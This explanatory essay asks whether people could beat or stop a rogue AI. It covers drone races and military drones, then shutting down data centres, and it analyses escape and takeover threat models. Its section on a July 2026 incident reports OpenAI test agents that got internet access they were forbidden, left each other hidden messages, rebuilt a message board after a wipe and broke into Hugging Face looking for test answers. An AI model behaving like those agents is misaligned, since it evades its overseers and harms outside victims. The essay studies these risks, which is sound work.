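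In seven flights with the network that won the time trial for AI teams, the drone crashed twice because hard turns pushed its accelerometer past the limit of 16 g (16 times normal gravity). On other flights, a badly placed cable corrupted the camera images, though the drone once completed both laps with half its images damaged. The drone had no way to detect other drones, and in a race between four AI drones it flew into another team's drone and came third.

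Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the drone had no preloaded map of the course, but Bahnam and colleagues write that it compared the gates in its images with a map of their expected positions. The map wasn't an unfair advantage, because human pilots also learn the course beforehand. However, a drone that relies on a map couldn't find its way through an unmapped building.

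### Abu Dhabi, January 2026

A human won the next contest. On 21 and 22 January 2026, the South Korean champion Minchan Kim faced a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, in a best-of-nine final. The AI drones again had one camera and an inertial sensor, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. The score was 4–4 after eight heats, and in the ninth the AI drone hit a gate and could not recover.

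In the early heats, Kim often let the AI drone lead and flew clean lines behind it until it crashed (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). Turbulence from the AI drone's rotors shook his drone. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said the difference was that Kim could carry on after a fall and her team's drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera and a nearby drone could disturb the sensors enough to cause a loss of control.

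*A2RL Season2* (Klimont, 2026) gives another team's example of the lighting problem. Some lamps in Abu Dhabi flicker with the 50-hertz power supply. People don't notice the flicker, but a camera whose shutter opens for only three milliseconds to avoid blur records it.

TII's drone was very fast when it flew alone, with a best time of 12.032 seconds according to Business Wire. Business Wire calls this a lap, but it almost certainly covers two, because Klimont writes that the time trial consisted of two laps and that his slower team flew single laps in about 8 seconds.

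Earlier tests between Kim and TII's drone had shown the same pattern. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) compared them first in a hall with motion capture, where the drone's developers had refined it, and then in a hangar without motion capture. Using only its own sensors, the drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap in the hall and Kim 4.71, although Kim's best lap was faster. In the hangar, Kim averaged 5.80 seconds and the drone 6.02. The drone's lap times hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds compared with Kim's 0.40. But it crashed four times, including three collisions with Kim, who recovered from two and kept flying.

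### Racing with other drones nearby

Training can reduce autonomous drones' collisions with opponents. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026), simulated drones practised against a varied set of other programs, including reckless ones that ignored the other drones. They learned to block opponents and to hold back when overtaking was unsafe. Four copies of a program that had trained alone collided at the first gate in 85 per cent of simulated races, whereas drones trained with varied opponents completed about 90 per cent of a four-drone race on average.

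The researchers then raced real drones against Schaepper, who by then had won five Swiss titles. An AI drone finished first in all five one-on-one races and in all four races between Schaepper and three AI drones. He completed an average of only 53 per cent of the course in the one-on-one races, and when he failed to finish, it was often because he had taken risks to catch up. But the AI drones got their own positions from motion capture and received the position and speed of every competitor, while Schaepper had only the picture from his drone. The experiment shows that AI can learn to race against other drones, but not that it can do so with a camera alone.

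| Contest | What the AI drone used | Races | Won by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, 2022 | Camera and inertial sensor | 25 | 15 |
| Delft in Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | Camera and inertial sensor | 3 | 3 |
| TII in Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | Camera and inertial sensor | 9 | 4 |
| Geles and colleagues, 2026 | Motion capture | 9 | 9 |

Without motion capture, the best AI drones and the best human pilots are about equal in a race. That is impressive because very few people can fly as fast as Kim. In the tests by Bosello and colleagues, the second- and third-best pilots were about 40 to 60 per cent slower than he was.

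Full-size autonomous racing cars were further behind human drivers. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that in the first A2RL car event, in 2024, the best autonomous car was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat. The autonomous cars' lap times improved drastically in the second season.

Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, compare Delft's victory to the defeat of human Go champions by the program AlphaGo in 2016 and 2017, and expect the victory to affect war. The comparison makes the matter look more settled than it is, since a human champion won nine months later. A battlefield also has no marked gates, and the opponent is trying to destroy the drone. But a drone that can't beat Kim would still be useful to an army if it flew as well as an average military operator, especially if copying it costs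 almost nothing.

### Reaction time, acceleration and radio links

Part of the computer's advantage is that it reacts sooner. Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between seeing something and sending a command at 40 milliseconds for Swift and 220 for expert pilots. During the delay, the machine travels

distance = speed × delay

A drone flying at 25 metres a second travels 5 metres during a pilot's 0.2-second delay and 1 metre during Swift's 40-millisecond delay. Pilots make up for much of the difference by planning ahead, which they can do because the gates don't move, so the delay matters most when something unexpected happens. It also matters less in slower machines. The tip of an excavator's arm moving at 1 metre a second travels only 20 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. Remote control was no great handicap in Beijing's half-marathon, where the robot with the fastest time had a human operator.

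Pilots who sit inside an aircraft also have to withstand its turns. A trained fighter pilot in a pressure suit can tolerate about 9 g for a short time before risking unconsciousness. The radius of a turn is

r = v² / a

where v is the speed and a the sideways acceleration. At 200 metres a second, a turn at 9 g has a radius of about 450 metres, and one at 15 g about 270. Engineers could build an uncrewed aircraft to turn that tightly, although it would need a stronger and heavier frame. But this is an advantage of leaving the cockpit empty, and a remote pilot on the ground would have it too.

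Remote pilots depend on a radio link, which adds delay and can be jammed. A picture relayed through a geostationary satellite, nearly 36,000 kilometres above the equator, takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the pilot, and the pilot's command takes as long to return. In those 0.48 seconds, a drone flying at 25 metres a second moves 12 metres, and it moves further while the pilot reacts. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. An autonomous drone with its sensors and computer on board can keep flying without the link, though jamming may still cut off its satellite navigation.

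The number of operators matters in a long conflict. Like a substation, a control post staffed day and night needs four or five people, or 4.2 on average if each works 40 hours a week. If one person can handle k machines at once, keeping M machines running takes

operators = 4.2 × M / k

At that rate, keeping one operator on each of 1,000 machines would take 4,200 people. If software did most of the steering and each person supervised 20 machines, it would take 210. Without supervision, nobody would be needed for steering, but the machines would still need people to charge, load and repair them.

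### Unfamiliar situations

Human operators are better at coping with situations they have never practised. Swift had no training in recovering from a crash, while the pilots could hit a gate at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked. Swift also flew at the same pace whether it was winning or losing, because it had no information about its opponent. A pilot with a clear lead could slow down for safety.

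People can also look for situations that software wasn't trained on. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a test in which engineers from DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent several days training a system to detect approaching people. They then asked eight Marines to reach it unnoticed, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

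The Marines were inventive, but they could experiment in safety. In a battle, people might not survive the first idea that failed. The engineers could also add somersaults and boxes to the training data, and the trick would then stop working on every copy of the system. People would have to keep inventing new tricks, and the usefulness of each might depend on how long it worked before the next update.

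### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

In August 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament of simulated close-range fights between aircraft. Eight teams entered AI programs. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0. Both sides flew a simulated F-16 armed only with a gun.

The simulator gave the software the other aircraft's exact position and speed, while Banger had to find his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The software also often flew straight at him and shot as they passed. Air Force training rules forbid this because of the risk of collision, but a collision in the simulator would have put no one in danger. Banger lasted longer in the final round after changing his tactics, but he never landed a hit.

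DARPA and the Air Force then put AI into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The AI first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other while closing at 1,200 miles an hour (1,900 km/h). Nobody fired weapons. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch control back to themselves, but DARPA reported in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights. The software also had to obey the safety rules that human pilots follow in training. Engineers did a lot of work between tests, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 flights.

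DARPA did not publish a score. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and later told CNBC that the AI was roughly even with an experienced pilot and would have done better against a less experienced one. This is one official's impression, but it describes a much closer contest than 5–0. The X-62A had no radar at the time, so the flights did not test whether the AI could find an enemy that was trying to hide. The aircraft also had to stay within limits its crew could survive.

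Most modern air combat takes place at distances where the pilots can't see each other. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in three exercises at this range. The last was against a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot on board when to fire. Saab called the flights a success but did not publish a record of wins. In December 2025, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28, working with two crewed aircraft, destroyed a target drone with a missile at the Woomera test range in South Australia. The test showed that the weapon worked against a target that did not fight back.

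### Drones in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, people and software operate under worse conditions than in any race. The most common attack drones there are adapted from racing drones. Each carries an explosive and is flown by a pilot wearing goggles several kilometres away. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in January 2026 that video had confirmed nearly 820,000 drone hits during 2025, and that drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed. The count comes from one side in the war, and a hit doesn't always destroy the target. Most of these drones came from Ukrainian manufacturers, which bought many of the parts from China.

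Most drones that a person steers all the way to the target miss. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43 per cent of his unit's flights hit the intended target. The figure fell to 20 to 30 per cent when he included missions the unit had to decline, for example because of bad weather or faulty equipment.

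The operator often loses the video feed just before impact, because hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends or a jammer near the target drowns it out. Automated final approach is meant to solve this. The operator marks the target on the screen from a few hundred metres away, and a small computer on the drone then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it without the radio link.

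Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The lower figures are well below Jajcay's 43 per cent, so a skilled unit would probably gain less than Bondar reported. Developers and officials also have reasons to quote their best results. Still, the explanation makes sense, because the software takes over where the radio link is weakest.

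Companies supply this software as an add-on. The American-German company Auterion agreed in 2025 to deliver 33,000 Pentagon-funded kits to Ukraine, and the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a cheaper module. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. It had a computer from NVIDIA's Jetson Orin family, which the racing drones in Abu Dhabi also used.

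Both armies have also found a way to beat jamming that keeps a human pilot in control. A cable-guided drone unwinds a glass fibre, as thin as fishing line, that carries the picture to the pilot and commands to the drone. Jammers have no effect on the fibre, and a signal travels 20 kilometres through it in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Russia used such drones on a large scale against Ukrainian supply roads in its Kursk region in the winter of 2024–25, and Ukraine soon followed. The spool's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry, and the fibre can snag or break.

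### Ground robots and the people behind them

Ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies to the front and wounded soldiers back. A few carry machine guns. Zelensky said in April 2026 that the robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position using only ground robots and drones, with none of their own soldiers there. People operated nearly all of these machines remotely.

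Keeping these robots in the field still takes human labour. Late in 2025 a Ukrainian unit reported that a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, had held a position for 45 days. Its crew brought it back about every 48 hours for ammunition, fresh batteries and maintenance. Without them it would have been useless by the third day, however strong or tireless it was compared with a soldier.

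The links are also a weakness because many machines share them. Many Ukrainian units control ground robots and relay drone images through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network. On 24 July 2025, a software fault shut down Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, and units along the whole front lost their connection. An AI that could cause such a failure would disable many remotely operated machines at once. The failure would affect cable-guided drones less, and autonomous drones would continue the tasks they already had.

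The racing drones, the X-62A's software and the tracking modules are narrow systems that people trained for one job. None of them could plan a campaign, so their results don't test how people would fare against a rogue AI. People on both sides in Ukraine build, charge, launch and replace their machines, and a rogue AI would need the same support from its own helpers or from captured equipment. The races and dogfights do show that people should not expect to win by being better operators, because software could already match most human pilots at flying the machines if an AI had them and the support they need.

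### When people and AI work together

People could also use AI on their own side, and combine human judgment with a computer's speed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this hope in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each combination with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. They measured the difference roughly as

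g = (score together − best score alone) / standard deviation

The average was −0.23, so the combinations did somewhat worse than the better of the two. They did better than people alone, by 0.64. An AI assistant therefore usually helps a person, but letting the AI do the whole job often works better.

The average combines tasks with very different results. Adding the AI improved the result when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made it worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The people who knew more about the task were probably better at telling when to trust the AI.

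Later evidence is similar for tasks where the AI is better, although it isn't an exact replication. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with ordinary resources scored 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent. The doctors often didn't take advantage of its answers, and some had little practice in using it.

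In nearly all of these experiments, people worked at a desk with time to think, and nobody was attacking the AI. In a war, a person may notice that somebody has deceived or hacked the software, an ability that tests with untampered data don't measure. An army might therefore want people involved even where they lower the average score.

How the person and the AI divide the work also matters. In many of the experiments, both judged the same case and the person made the final decision. When a drone's final approach is automated, the operator chooses the target while the picture is clear, and the software steers after the link becomes unreliable. Each does the part it is better at, so the operator's slow reactions matter less. But once the link is lost, the operator cannot call the drone off if a civilian walks into view.

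## Switching off or destroying the hardware an AI runs on

If people can switch off the computers an AI runs on, they don't have to defeat its robots or drones. Every copy of an AI runs on chips in some building, and the chips need electricity, cooling and usually a network link. This may be people's biggest physical advantage, but how much it helps depends on how many buildings the AI is using and whether anyone knows which ones.

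### From a gigawatt to one server

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 in Tennessee and 824 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases such estimates on evidence like satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so New Carlisle may not be larger than Colossus 2.

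The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Nobody can hide a site that uses as much electricity as a city. It also depends on large transformers and outdoor cooling equipment, which are easy to damage and slow to replace.

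Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* gives instructions for running it on eight H200 chips in one server. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, like a powerful electric shower. The power available at New Carlisle would be enough for

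1,037,000 kW / 10 kW ≈ 100,000 servers

New Carlisle uses different chips, so this compares only the electricity. One server can also work on many tasks at once.

Smaller models need even less. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that did as well on benchmarks as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Companies don't publish the size of their closed models, so a copy of one might need several servers, but these would still fit in an ordinary office building.

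The file is also easy to move. NVIDIA gives the size of DeepSeek's weights as 832 gibibytes, or about 893 gigabytes, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with other software, gives about 960. Either version fits on a one-terabyte drive. A byte is eight bits, so copying 893 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes

893 × 8 / 1 ≈ 7,100 seconds

or about two hours. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. With a limit of one megabyte per second, the same copy would take about ten days, which would give people much longer to notice.

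### What pulling the plug requires

People could stop a dangerous AI by switching off its hardware if they notice the danger in time, know where the AI is running, can reach the hardware, are willing to switch it off and can withstand the losses from doing so.

If the site is known and its owner cooperates, the staff can easily stop the programs or open the circuit breakers. Cutting the power line from outside works more slowly, because the site's batteries and diesel generators take over. Some sites also have their own gas turbines. If the site is in another country, that country's government has to agree, or somebody has to attack the site.

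People may hesitate because a false alarm costs money. If stopping a system costs C and failing to stop a dangerous one costs D, stopping it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is greater than

C / D

If a day's pause costs $50 million and an escaped AI would do $10 billion of damage, the pause is worth it when the chance of an escape is above 0.5 per cent. So companies should act on quite weak evidence when a pause is cheap. But somebody has to be responsible for the decision. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response.

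Switching off hardware becomes more harmful as people come to rely on it. In September 2025, a battery fire at a single government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline, some of them for weeks, although its computers were doing ordinary office work. Stopping an AI during a test delays a company's work, but stopping one that hospitals and power companies use every hour could kill people, unless those hospitals and companies have kept a manual fallback. An AI that became useful before it became dangerous would therefore be harder to switch off than one that people distrusted from the start.

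### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of whether people notice in time and know where an AI is running. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, in which agents have to break into software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck found a way onto the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software. They left each other messages on that server and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

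OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff traced suspicious traffic to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI took the compromised server offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
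| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI led to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models |
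| 29 July | They found another version from the same family and shut it down |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days but could not tell whose AI was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the intrusion to autonomous agents but said it did not know which model they used. It considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model running anywhere. The agents had worked through many short-lived virtual computers and public services. On 16 July, Hugging Face could remove them from its own systems, but it did not know which hardware to switch off.

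OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in nine days after it began. It found Hugging Face passwords and keys in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and it contacted the company. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. Each company had part of the answer and learned the rest from the other. A less cooperative AI developer could have delayed the discovery a lot.

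The alert of 27 June is more worrying, because by then OpenAI's staff knew where the agents were and could have stopped them with a command. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff who dealt with the server in early July did not understand what the message board meant. Most of what the public knows about May and June comes from OpenAI. The company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

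Stopping everything also took time. OpenAI owned the research systems and had help from outside experts, but it did not find the last version until ten days after the alert of 19 July. Meanwhile, agents running on a different model had found keys and code that the earlier agents left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. So after people stop an AI, they also have to remove anything it left behind that others could use.

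This was in one way an easy case, because the agents were looking for test answers and still depended on a model that OpenAI could shut down. If an AI tried to copy itself to someone else's hardware, nine days would be far too slow, since the copying might take two hours.

### One known site and many hidden copies

People can stop an AI that runs at one known site by switching off that site. If it has copied itself to many places, they have to find every copy to be rid of it. Suppose that investigators find each copy with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they find all n copies is

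pⁿ

If people have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy of an AI, independent of the others, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding all of 10 copies and a 37 per cent chance of finding all of 100. For 1,000 copies, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Switching off a server doesn't delete the weights on its disk, so somebody could start that copy again later.

But people could make the AI much weaker without finding every copy. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would need the computing power of many large data centres, which people can find. A few hundred copies on rented servers could still do the kind of harm a criminal gang does, such as stealing money or breaking into networks, but they would have to pay for the servers, and the cloud company could close their accounts.

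Closing the largest sites might still leave plenty of hardware. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database have an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR argued in 2024 that rogue agents might run on hidden groups of bought or rented servers, which authorities could find hard to shut down. Most of the hardware outside Epoch AI's list has a lawful owner who could switch it off, but the owner would first have to know that a rogue AI was using it.

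### An electromagnetic pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that was spreading around the world and threatening humanity. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. The paper is therefore about an AI with hidden copies, and its pessimistic conclusions don't apply to one running at a single known site. Neither an electromagnetic pulse nor an internet shutdown would require finding the copies, but both would affect everyone's equipment.

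A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces a pulse that creates voltages in wires below. The fast part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre. In a one-centimetre piece of metal that acts as an antenna, this gives

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which can destroy small electronic components. Longer wires pick up more. A slower part of the pulse can damage the power grid.

Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding reduces the field by 20 decibels, a factor of ten, so the same centimetre of metal would get 50 volts. Vermeer thinks the design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. Nobody knows how much of the equipment inside would fail, and he sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse.

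Each explosion also covers less ground than people might expect. To reach full strength on the ground, the warhead has to explode less than 100 kilometres up, and only about 100,000 square kilometres would then get more than three-quarters of that strength. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

with gaps between them to let the atmosphere recover.

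A pulse could do people enormous damage, because they would lose the electricity, phones and computers they needed to fight the AI. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover sooner than people did. Other nuclear powers might also think the United States was starting a nuclear war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that people who know the targets would probably do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region.

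### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown is meant to stop an AI from spreading and to keep its copies from working together. But the internet has no main switch. Vermeer looked at three ways to interrupt it.

Networks constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest ones withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would have to control companies around the world to do this, and most of the largest networks are probably based abroad. An AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

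Attacking the domain name system, which turns names such as "example.com" into numerical addresses, would be easier. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the root servers' records, so most lookups would probably still work for about a day. People need names because numbers are hard to remember, but a program can store the numbers and connect without looking them up.

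Governments could also disconnect the hardware from the internet. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private lines would still carry some data.

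Vermeer's doubts about the less physical methods fit what happened in July. When OpenAI rebuilt its server and wiped the message board, the agents made a new board by writing messages in folder names. Agents that can do this are unlikely to need the domain name system.

Any of these methods would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from each computer. They would have to organise that work without the internet, after losing much of their banking and emergency communication. The harm would be smaller if essential services could run for months without outside networks, which the Australian and US governments now advise them to be able to do. Few services are likely to be ready for that, so shutting down the whole internet would probably hurt people before it hurt the AI.

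### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's other option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. His colleague Edward Geist suggested "digital vermin", which would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Both tools would have to break into computers, many of them owned by innocent people. Hunter/killer AI would also have to stay under human control, and the limits needed for that might make it too weak to win. Its one big advantage would be that people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power in small pieces. Vermeer thinks tools like these are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but he calls them highly speculative.

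Hugging Face's investigation of an attack gives some evidence that AI is useful in defence. The company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own hardware. Analysing an attack afterwards is much easier than hunting an opponent that fights back, but the case does show that defenders would lose their own AI tools if every large model were switched off at once.

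### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents, shows how hard it could be for officials to choose among such measures. Smith and colleagues ran it in two-hour sessions in 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials, seven of whom had held senior posts, and 33 analysts.

At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in scenario time, the players learned that AI agents had done it on their own. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

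If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to ready forces in case China moved against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help.

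Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspicious data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots. But the players doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or what to unplug first, and they would have needed help from manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some players suggested building physical off switches into machines. In two of the groups, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

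Most of the players had never held the jobs they were playing, but the week of uncertainty seems realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to identify the attacker, even though they were cooperating and nobody suspected a foreign government.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Governments could also try to stop a dangerous AI before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states can deter each other from racing to build a superintelligent AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

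Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to building such an AI would frighten its rivals, because it might use the AI to dominate them or might lose control of it. Either would be so bad for the rivals that they would rather attack the project than let it finish. A state that expects this would not make the attempt, or would agree to limits. The attacks could begin with spying and hidden interference in training, then move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and end with the bombing of data centres. They advise states to make these steps clear to each other and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

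The plan takes advantage of the largest sites being few and visible, but a rival also has to know when to attack. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued in 2025 that states could not see clearly enough how far along a project was, or be confident that sabotage would stop it. Satellites can show a cooling tower but not what a model has learned. In July, OpenAI's security staff did not understand what agents on their own network were doing, so a foreign spy might easily misjudge the agents too.

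Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear limits, and that states could watch for AI systems taking over AI research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks states would have to act before that point, because progress might then become too fast for anyone to respond. But a state that attacks earlier has weaker evidence of danger, which makes the risk of war harder to justify.

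Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under this plan a state would attack first, against a rival that may not have harmed anyone. The plan is closer to the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet delayed uranium enrichment but did not end it. After the United States bombed three Iranian sites in June 2025, American estimates of the delay ranged from months to about two years. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base, and a state with nuclear weapons could retaliate much more severely.

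AI data centres are easier to destroy than uranium centrifuges under a mountain, but AI projects may be easier to restart if the developers have kept the weights and code elsewhere. Replacing the chips and the building could still take a year or more. Sabotage would therefore work best against training runs that need an enormous site, and would do little to stop a model that other people can already run on one server.

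Mueller has since co-written a paper proposing a different approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, by making its systems more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled military threats. The strategy doesn't try to restrict the pace of AI. It doesn't require anyone to judge correctly when a rival's project has become dangerous, and it is much less likely to start a war. But it leaves the project running, so the preparations would have to work against whatever AI the project produced.
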